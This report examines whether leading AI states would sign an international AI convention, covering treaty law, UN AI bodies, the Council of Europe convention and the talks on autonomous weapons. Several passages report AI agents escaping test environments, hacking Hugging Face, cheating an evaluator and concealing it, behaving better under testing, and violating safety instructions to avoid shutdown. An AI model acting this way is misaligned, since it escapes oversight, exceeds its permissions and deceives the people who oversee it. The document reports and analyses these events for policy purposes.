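# Prospects for an International Convention on AI That the Leading AI States Would Sign

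## What is an international convention, and what would one on AI contain?

An international convention is a written agreement between states that is binding in international law. States have concluded conventions on the sea, the ozone layer, the rights of children and many weapons, but the United Nations (UN) has no convention on artificial intelligence (AI). In the opening debate of the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers brought up AI, compared with five speakers four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

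Most of those governments would give up little by signing a convention on advanced AI, since they have no such systems to restrain. The United States and China would give up more, because their companies build the most capable ones. Whether they would sign depends on politics, what a signature commits a state to, and what the text would contain.

### Treaties, resolutions and declarations

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* treats "convention" and "treaty" as synonyms in their general sense, and adds that diplomats now mostly use "convention" for formal treaties open to a large number of states.

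"Declaration" is a more ambiguous term. Negotiators often choose it to signal that they are stating aspirations and creating no legal duties, as with the Rio Declaration of 1992. Yet the declaration that Britain and China made on Hong Kong in 1984 is a treaty. Whether a declaration is a treaty depends on whether the states meant to create legal rights and duties, and governments generally don't mean to do so in the declarations they issue at the end of AI summits.

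General Assembly resolutions fall short for a different reason, because the Assembly has no power to legislate. The UN Charter lets it make recommendations to member states, but its resolutions do not bind them, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. Only Security Council resolutions can. For example, a government would not break the law by ignoring a 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, quoted by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2025), that "calls upon" governments to finish a draft text "with a view to future negotiation".

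Resolutions, declarations and sets of principles are known as non-binding instruments. They can carry political weight, but a government's support for one is weak evidence that it would accept the same words in a treaty, because it took on no legal obligation by agreeing.

### From mandate to entry into force

A treaty usually begins with a mandate, a decision by a body of states to allow negotiations on a given subject in a given forum. States can fight over its wording. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that do excessive or indiscriminate harm, have for years discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems, machines that find and strike targets without intervention by a human operator. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The phrase appears in the United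 Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. This wording let the experts draft text suitable for a treaty although the parties had not agreed to have one.

During negotiation, states bargain over the text. The CCW experts, who had not yet begun formal treaty negotiations, spent 30 days of official meetings over three years on a "rolling text" that their chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. Adoption then fixes the wording but creates no duties, even for the states that voted for the text.

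Signature comes next, and for most large treaties it is an intermediate step. A signature of this type expresses a state's willingness "to continue the treaty-making process", according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Under the Vienna Convention, the signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to join.

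Ratification is a state's consent to the treaty's obligations. After signing, a government has time to win approval at home (in the United States, from two thirds of the Senate) and to pass any laws the treaty requires. A US president can therefore sign a convention that never binds the country. States may also attach reservations, which exempt them from particular provisions, unless the treaty forbids them or they would defeat its purpose.

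The treaty binds only the states that have consented to it, and only once it enters into force. Most large treaties enter into force after a set number of ratifications. Some also require ratification by a certain category of states, as the United Nations guide notes. If an AI convention required ratification by both the United States and China, neither would have to restrain itself before the other did, but either could keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. Without that requirement, the convention might enter into force within a few years, among states that build no advanced AI.

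### Majority and consensus

The two main ways to adopt a text are by consensus, without a vote, and by voting. Under consensus, a single objection can block the text. Consensus is looser than unanimity, since a government may dislike parts of a text and still let it through. According to the United Nations page on decisions, about 80% of General Assembly resolutions pass by consensus.

The CCW works by consensus, which constrained its November 2026 conference. By August, over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW, had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The conference instead agreed to keep talking and to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*,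 reported that Russia had blocked formal negotiations; activists quoted by ABC News also blamed the United States.

Vetoes also affect the drafting. The experts reached consensus on a report on 4 September 2026, but according to the United Nations transcript, Austria's delegate complained a few days later that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

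The other way to adopt a text is by vote. By default, the Vienna Convention requires a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting at an international conference. If all 193 UN members voted, 129 could adopt a convention on AI over the objections of the United States, China and 62 others.

The majority would then have a treaty that doesn't bind the states that stayed out, because a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without its consent. The Vienna Convention does allow for a treaty's rule to become binding on non-parties as custom, meaning a general practice that states accept as law. But a custom on advanced AI seems unlikely to form against the practice of the two states that build most of it. So a government that wants no limits can block the text in a consensus forum and ignore it after a majority vote. Majority voting may be worth something because it can produce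 a treaty when consensus fails, but the treaty would still need the same states' consent to bind them.

### Frontier AI and the dangers in view

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier state is one whose companies or agencies build such models. At the end of 2026, the frontier states are mainly the United States and China, which is some months behind. This gap is small enough to affect the whole argument about treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

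People who want a treaty worry about several things. One is misuse. On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued there that AI makes expertise for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to get, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Another worry is loss of human control, where an AI system pursues a task in ways its operators did not intend and cannot readily stop. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI, an American company, broke out of its test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

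Military use is a separate worry, because the harm may come from a system working exactly as its owner wishes. All of these dangers cross borders, which is the basic case for international action. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it, because people can use AI products from abroad and the effects of misuse and accidents spread between countries. The paper also recognized that the geopolitical rewards of AI give states a reason to regulate too little. Competitiveness was already a common argument against regulation in 2023.

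### What the text could ask for

"A convention on AI" could mean at least four quite different documents.

The mildest convention would set out general principles. For example, it might require each party to take appropriate measures, under its own law, to keep AI systems under human oversight. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is broadly of this type. Such principles constrain a frontier state little, since it decides for itself what is "appropriate" and no inspector checks. Even the talks on autonomous weapons, where agreement is scarce, have produced some agreed principles. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of the CCW expert group, had provisional consensus in December 2025 that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The states most attached to autonomous weapons could accept that sentence because it restates what they already take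 the law to be.

Safety limits on frontier AI are at the other end of the scale. The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that fears superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, shows how far such limits could go. Its central clause limits the computing power used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a million billion billion operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

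The ceiling is lower than it may sound, since it would have outlawed the training of two models that were not at the very front in 2025. By the paper's estimates, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

A ceiling on compute would not be enough by itself. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability threefold each year, so after two years a training run at the limit would achieve what had once taken nine times as much computation. The draft therefore also restricts research into AI algorithms. It relies unusually heavily on verification, the means by which parties check one another's compliance. More than 16 top-end chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) could be kept together only in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuing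 physical access.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks to their proposal: the loss of beneficial AI capabilities, the end of the American technological lead, the risk that inspections leak sensitive information, and costs to industry and financial markets. They also concede that leaders lack the political will to adopt it, though they think this would change if leaders understood the danger.

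Safety clauses could require less than a training ban. Ho and colleagues mention protocols under which developers assess a system's dangerous capabilities before training or release. If a convention required states to impose such assessments at home, a frontier state would lose some time and some secrecy, but not its lead. Its government might well accept that duty while refusing the training ban.

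A convention could also limit military uses of AI. The *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposes a clause banning autonomous weapons that the presence or approach of a person can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC wants this ban because it can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The draft under discussion in August 2026 did not include the ban. It also no longer included an earlier rule that limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

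Much of what remained, such as a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit, applies existing humanitarian law. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for restrictions beyond that law, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. A clause like the ICRC's would deny a military power a weapon it may want. It would also leave that power unsure whether its rivals were complying, because whether a drone waits for a human command depends largely on its software, which outsiders cannot easily inspect.

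A convention could establish liability for harm caused by AI without restricting the technology itself. A clause might oblige each party to ensure prompt compensation when an AI system developed or operated under its jurisdiction causes damage in another country. Suppose the agents that broke into Hugging Face had wiped the records of a hospital in Brazil. Under such a clause, the United States would have to pay or ensure that OpenAI did. No frontier state would have to stop training models or admit inspectors to its data centres, and its armed forces could be exempt. But unlike a mutual ceiling on compute, the bargain would be lopsided, because the frontier states would usually be the defendants and most of the benefit would go to people in other countries.

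These provisions do not all have to be in one treaty. States can agree on a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves specific ones to later agreements called protocols. For ozone, states adopted a convention in 1985 and then the Montreal Protocol, which contained the substantive obligations, in 1987. States consent to each protocol separately, so a leading AI state could join an AI convention of general principles without signing its protocols on compute or liability.

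## What has the United Nations achieved on AI so far?

Since March 2024 the UN General Assembly has adopted a series of texts on civilian AI, appointed a scientific panel and opened a recurring conference on how to govern the technology. These steps can be useful without binding governments, and a reasonable way to judge them is by which of four things they have given states: shared evidence about AI, a permanent forum for discussing it, agreed rules, and binding duties. By December 2026 the UN had provided the evidence and the forum, although the United States keeps its distance from the forum. The agreed rules go no further than general principles, and there are no binding duties.

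### Two resolutions, an advisory body and a compact

The United States and China each led one of the General Assembly's first two resolutions on civilian AI, and both passed without a vote. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*, an American draft that more than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese draft on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, which had over 140 co-sponsors.

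The American text has the stronger language. It calls on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions cited the resolution as support for bans or moratoria on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. That is a generous reading, because the passage covers the use of AI systems, not their development. Like other general principles, it places almost no burden on a frontier state, which probably explains how the United States and China could both endorse it.

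In 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body of outsiders to advise on what the UN itself should do about AI. Its 39 members included technology executives, officials and academics from countries such as the United States, Russia and Japan, according to Reuters reporter Antoni Slodkowski. One problem it dealt with was how few governments have any say in AI governance. By the UN's count, only seven countries, all developed, belonged to all the significant international AI governance initiatives, according to the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025).

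In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the advisory body proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue open to every state. It considered recommending a new international agency for AI but decided against it at that stage. The members thought that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. The report did not say how serious the risks would have to be, and governments can disagree about that for a long time.

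States took up the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* describes the Compact as the first universal agreement between governments on digital cooperation and AI governance. However, the Compact is non-binding because it is an annex to a General Assembly resolution.

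### The vote on the Panel

Setting up the two bodies promised in the Compact took almost another year. Spain and Costa Rica ran the negotiations, and on 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus. It created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military matters.

The AI resolution passed without a vote, though the United States could have forced one. According to the UN record of the meeting, the American delegate did so the same morning on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

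By February 2026 Washington had changed its approach. When the Assembly met on the 12th to appoint the Panel's members, the American delegate asked for a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to return to its core missions and stop trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century. The vote was 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's ties to Russian state institutions.

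The United Nations approved appointments to a 40-member scientific panel on the impact of AI by a margin of 115 votes, with the United States opposed. China, Russia and the United States' allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Associated Press report *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (WTOP, 2026). One vote about appointments is limited evidence of the American position, but it is better evidence than the earlier consensus because the American delegate gave reasons. The United States voted against the appointments rather than letting them pass without objection, even though the panel had no power to regulate anything.

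### How the Panel works

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them for three years. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial and professional interests. No more than two members may share a nationality. China has two members, and so does the United States, which voted against the Panel. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

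The Panel's job is to assess existing research. It must give the Dialogue a report every year and may also write shorter briefs on subjects it chooses. It may not set rules or prescribe policy, and the resolution excludes military AI from its work.

Neither the UN nor any government approves the AI Panel's findings, whereas the member governments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) approve the summary of each report line by line. Independence lets the AI Panel work faster, and it published a preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. But no government has endorsed the report, so a government can later reject a finding about the dangers of AI without contradicting anything it approved.

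### What the Panel has reported

The preliminary report covers topics from crop forecasts to sexualised deepfakes of children. Its most important findings for a treaty concern who builds AI and who can check it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%.

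Outsiders know much less about these systems than the companies that build them do. The companies design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results the companies choose to share. The tests are also becoming less reliable because some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better in tests than in use. The Panel said governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which they can either act now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence that may come too late.

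The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision, will follow their instructions. In laboratory experiments, some systems had violated safety instructions so that they would not be shut down. When the report came out, Bengio went further in a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), saying that science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

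The members also said they did not know how much AI raises the risk that a non-state group deliberately starts a pandemic, or which regulations work. They counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to corporate codes of ethics, but found little evidence of what these achieve in practice. The Panel can therefore offer negotiators drafting a convention many options, but little evidence about which safety rules to copy.

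By September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had a real incident to study, in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that the agents were active from May to July and that no human directed the individual steps. The agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Around 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

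The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew two lessons. The first concerned lapses in basic cybersecurity, which companies and national regulators could fix on their own. The second, which has more bearing on a treaty, was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they have done. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The Panel also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is a reason for governments to at least pool what they know.

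A sceptical government could fairly point to the brief's limits. The Panel has no power to inspect anything itself, and its members relied on published research, disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, and an independent investigation by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The brief gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations. Instead, it reviewed how fields such as aviation and nuclear power handle dangerous systems, for instance through incident reporting and independent scrutiny.

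The UN has therefore quickly given governments shared evidence on AI. Every government now has the same account of the Hugging Face breach, from scientists it did not choose. But the quality of the evidence will depend on what AI companies agree to disclose, unless states give someone the right to demand more.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. The ambassadors of two small states, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, chaired it. Governments, companies, civil society groups and individuals had sent more than 1,500 written submissions over six months of consultations, according to the UN (2026).

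More than half of the UN's members attended the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by each of the counts below, though the counts vary. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from the civil society digital policy project CADE, gives more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. The UN also gives the figure of 163. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. The co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

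The United States was the notable exception. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) described its "absence" and its decision to stay outside the Dialogue or at its edges. They thought this sent a signal to smaller states that tend to follow American policy.

The co-chairs observed four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

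- AI holds great promise, provided that states weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
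- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

A government would be unlikely to object to any of these points. Part of the fourth is an agreement to identify "areas of possible convergence". None of the four deals with loss of control, limits on frontier models or compensation for harm, although the Panel had presented its findings on the first day, and none proposes a treaty.

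Civil society groups had wanted much more. The five coalitions asked the co-chairs to make precaution the baseline for developing AI, to call for international cooperation on liability, and to list "red lines", uses that states should prohibit or suspend. Their examples included mass biometric surveillance and AI that significantly increases the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also complained that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little voice in Geneva, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly to each other.

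Aneja and Gupta, of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, had a more basic objection. Researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms, they argued, so another place to discuss them does little good unless it leads to action. They want the Dialogue to separate open questions from settled ones and to start setting expectations on the settled ones, such as mandatory disclosure by frontier companies. They also criticised the near-silence on AI in warfare and domestic surveillance. The complaint about warfare is better directed at the governments that wrote resolution 79/325, which excludes military AI from the Dialogue. But that exclusion did not prevent delegates from discussing police surveillance.

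So the UN has a forum, and most of the world uses it. Its second session is due in New York in May 2027.

### The Security Council

Unlike the Assembly, the Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China are permanent members and can veto any resolution that would bind them. So far the Council's sessions on AI have been briefings and debates.

France convened the Security Council's briefing on frontier AI on 23 September 2026, and its foreign minister chaired it. Press accounts differ on how often the Council had discussed AI before, but it had held at least three formal meetings devoted to the subject, called by Britain in July 2023, the United States in December 2024 and South Korea in September 2025. Washington's position has shifted since the 2024 meeting, which its secretary of state chaired. Less than two years later, its representative at the French briefing warned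 against letting international dialogue "drift toward global governance".

According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the French briefing that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. This was an example of the risks the Council was discussing. Heads of AI companies also put proposals to the Council. The two frontier states took opposite positions on what the UN should do.

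On 24 November the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in an era of rapid technological change. Guterres warned there of risks to peace and security, including the possible use of AI in nuclear command systems, which he called "a recipe for catastrophe".

### Guterres's risk-management framework

Guterres developed his main proposal to governments over about ten weeks in the autumn. On 16 September he asked the countries at the frontier of AI to contact one another, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. He also favoured an international summit on AI, but said there was no time to prepare one for that month's General Assembly meetings, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

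Six days later, in his last address to the General Assembly as Secretary-General, he called for a "multilateral AI risk management framework" with credible and independent oversight. He compared the task to the Cold War, when rival powers set up channels to prevent misunderstandings and manage escalation, ITWeb reported. The same week he welcomed an appeal by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, for an independent supervisory body.

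On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, he added a deadline, urging UN members to establish the framework by 2027, according to The Brussels Times. The next day he told the Council that cooperation should cover common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also wanted the companies that build the systems to be accountable, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are.

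This is the closest the UN's leadership has come to proposing rules for frontier AI, and it is still vague about their legal force. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in the same speech Guterres repeated his call for negotiations on a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons. For frontier AI he asked for a "framework", which could be a non-binding instrument. After ten years in the job he knew the difference between the two terms, and he may have chosen the weaker one because a treaty seemed out of reach.

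The Secretary-General's second term ends on 31 December 2026, so pressing for the deadline will fall to a successor, who may have other priorities. The office also has little leverage over the states concerned. A Secretary-General can propose a framework, but only governments can agree to one, and the United States has cut its funding to the UN.

### Groundwork for a treaty, or a substitute for one

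People who see these bodies as a first step toward a binding agreement have a good precedent in climate change. States created the IPCC in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990. The General Assembly opened treaty negotiations that year, and governments signed the UN's framework convention on climate change in 1992. AI now has a scientific panel and a forum, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), published before the Geneva session, proposes a sequenced "roadmap" for the Dialogue. The advisory body's reasoning also supports going further. It held off on proposing a strong institution until the risks grew more serious, and a reader of the Panel's September brief could well conclude that they have.

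The IPCC is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the United States helped to set it up but voted against appointing the AI Panel. The roadmap's stated aims are only an orderly process and support for carrying out the Pact and the Compact, neither of which is binding.

Others suspect that the discussions are a substitute for a treaty. A government under pressure to act on AI can send a minister to Geneva, endorse human rights and capacity-building, and go home with no new obligations. According to the Panel's FAQ, the Dialogue "is not a regulatory or enforcement body". Aneja and Gupta do not accuse anyone of bad faith, but they describe a process that fits this suspicion, in which well-documented problems keep coming back for more discussion.

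The suspicion that states support these UN bodies as a harmless alternative to regulation fits China better than the United States. China voted for the Panel, and its delegate asked the members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". A UN process that concentrates on helping developing countries suits Beijing because it wins goodwill and places no limit on Chinese models. If Washington also saw these bodies as a harmless alternative, it would have good reason to take part and praise them. Instead, its officials have attacked them as overreach and a step towards global governance, which suggests they think the bodies could lead to regulation and oppose that.

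More evidence from the Panel probably won't change that. The American delegate objected in February on grounds of sovereignty and competition, and she did not dispute any finding about the dangers of AI. A better report might persuade a government that doubted the risks, but it wouldn't resolve an objection to UN involvement. It could still matter indirectly, by influencing legislators or voters in the United States, or by giving negotiators in another forum facts that both sides accept.

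Neither body currently has a mandate to negotiate, which is the first thing a treaty needs. The next obvious occasion to seek that mandate is in 2027, when the Dialogue meets in New York and the Assembly holds a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact.

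## What has happened to the attempts at binding treaties on AI?

The UN bodies on AI have no mandate to negotiate, so governments have pursued binding agreements elsewhere. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In July 2026 China and 28 other states signed an agreement to found an AI organisation in Shanghai.

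The United States signed the European convention and China signed the Shanghai agreement, but neither signed both. The two countries belong to the CCW, where talks have not produced a treaty. The attempts can be compared by who drafted the text, what it requires, which frontier states accepted it, and what the drafters gave up to win their acceptance.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe set up a committee in 2019 to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible, and a second committee began drafting one in 2022. According to the Council of Europe, all 46 members took part, along with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China was not among them. The Council adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and left it open to states outside Europe, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*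 (2024), by the advocacy group CAIDP.

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law requires parties to make sure that activities throughout the life of an AI system respect principles such as human dignity, equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. Some duties are more concrete. If a welfare office used an AI system to decide who gets a disability payment, the state would have to document the system, give rejected claimants enough information to challenge both the decision and the use of the system, and make sure they could complain to an authority. People must also be able to tell when they are dealing with a machine.

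Parties must also assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, repeat those assessments over time, and act on the results. Each government decides for itself whether any use of AI is harmful enough to ban or suspend. A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, would review how states carry out the convention and make recommendations.

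The convention's exemptions matter more for frontier AI than its duties do. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It does not cover national defence at all, and it covers research and development only where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

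The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from test environments. A lawyer could argue that such testing falls back under the convention, since agents that escape onto the internet can affect people's rights. But OpenAI is a private company, and the convention treats private companies differently from governments.

Public authorities, and companies acting on their behalf, must follow the convention's rules. For all other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles and obligations directly and taking "other appropriate measures" that fit the convention's purpose. Norway chose the direct option when it signed. The EU did so when it ratified, and declared it would apply the principles to companies through its 2024 AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not name any. The United States had not declared a choice by late October 2026.

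This arrangement was a compromise. Press reports from early 2024 described the United States as leading a group of governments outside the EU that wanted the treaty to cover public bodies and leave the regulation of companies to each state. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies too. Under the final clause, the EU can point to its existing law, and the United States can make a commitment without subjecting American AI companies to the convention's detailed rules.

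Some of the exemptions reflect European positions as well as American ones. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 keeps national defence out of its work. European governments had also kept military and national security uses out of the AI Act, so they had their own reasons to want the same here. The choice over private companies looks like the real concession made to secure American participation, and it is a serious one for anybody worried about frontier AI, because private companies build nearly all of it.

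### Signed by many, ratified by one

In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the EU and 20 states. Ten, including the United States, Britain and Israel, signed on the opening day, 5 September 2024. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025 and Albania, the most recent signatory, in June 2026, but China has not signed.

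Six of the eleven outside states that helped draft the text, including Australia and Mexico, have not signed it either, so even taking part in the drafting is a poor predictor of signing.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI was not in force two years after it opened for signature. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so the convention needs four more ratifications, including at least three from members. EU countries have not signed separately, so those three would probably have to come from the 15 non-EU members that have signed, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland or Ukraine.

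The delay is partly procedural. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business paper, notes that signing a treaty is easier than getting it through a parliament and several ministries. It cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that its form is binding but that, for now, a signature mostly expresses support. Governments that have signed can already say they back the first binding treaty on AI, and ratification would add little to their reputation.

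Portfolio also gives a more political reason. Once the convention entered into force, the Conference of the Parties would begin its work. It could not punish anyone, but it would interpret the convention and could, over time, develop shared expectations of what a party must do. A government that finds the text vague enough to accept today might worry about how others will interpret it in ten years.

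The EU had less to worry about because its AI Act is already stricter and more detailed than the convention. So the only party to ratify is the one that had to change least. That fits the idea that governments accept treaties that require little change from them, though one ratification is weak evidence.

### Two tiers of autonomous weapons

The pivotal states for a treaty on autonomous weapons, including the United States, China, Russia and India, are already among the 128 parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of these states can block a protocol it dislikes.

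A soldier who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that some military drones are not autonomous, because a person decides each strike, and that some autonomous weapons do not use AI. A protocol on autonomous weapons would therefore be only partly a treaty on AI. Still, it is the closest governments have come to negotiating binding limits on a use of AI that the strongest military powers want for themselves.

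Most supporters of a protocol want it to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, but they disagree about which to ban. The ICRC would ban weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people. It would restrict the rest, for example by limiting their targets and where and how long they operate. Stop Killer Robots wants much the same, with a ban on any system that humans cannot meaningfully control.

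The government experts who drafted elements of an instrument between 2024 and 2026 also used two tiers. But their bans mostly restated existing law, so a military power could accept them without giving up any weapon it considers legal.

### The votes in New York

At the CCW's previous review conference, in December 2021, states sent the subject of autonomous weapons back to the experts, and the United States said that it preferred a non-binding text, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Washington argued that such a text would clarify what international law requires and promote responsible behaviour. Biden was president at the time, so the American preference for a non-binding outcome predates the current administration.

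According to Stop Killer Robots, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly called for new international law on autonomous weapons in October 2023, and the Secretary-General asked states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument". Treaty supporters also turned to the UN General Assembly because it decides by majority, so Russia and the United States could not block a resolution there, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group.

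The first vote on a resolution about lethal autonomous weapons came on 1 November 2023, in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports 164 votes in favour, five against and eight abstentions. The United States voted in favour, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023). Russia, India, Belarus, Mali and Niger voted against, and China abstained. The resolution asked only for states' views and a report from the Secretary-General, but Russia objected that it would undermine the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and its expert group.

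In December 2024 the full Assembly adopted another resolution by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions. According to the UN, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed it. Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that the resolution set up informal talks in New York in 2025, open to non-governmental organisations. The United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained.

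India moved from opposition to abstention, and China abstained again. The other abstainers included Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Most of these countries border Russia, and Ukraine was already fighting it with drones. Smaller states, like great powers, can want to avoid commitments that limit their future choices.

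The texts had become more demanding by 1 December 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution asking the CCW to finish a draft with future negotiations in view. The resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed with 164 votes in favour, six against and seven abstentions.

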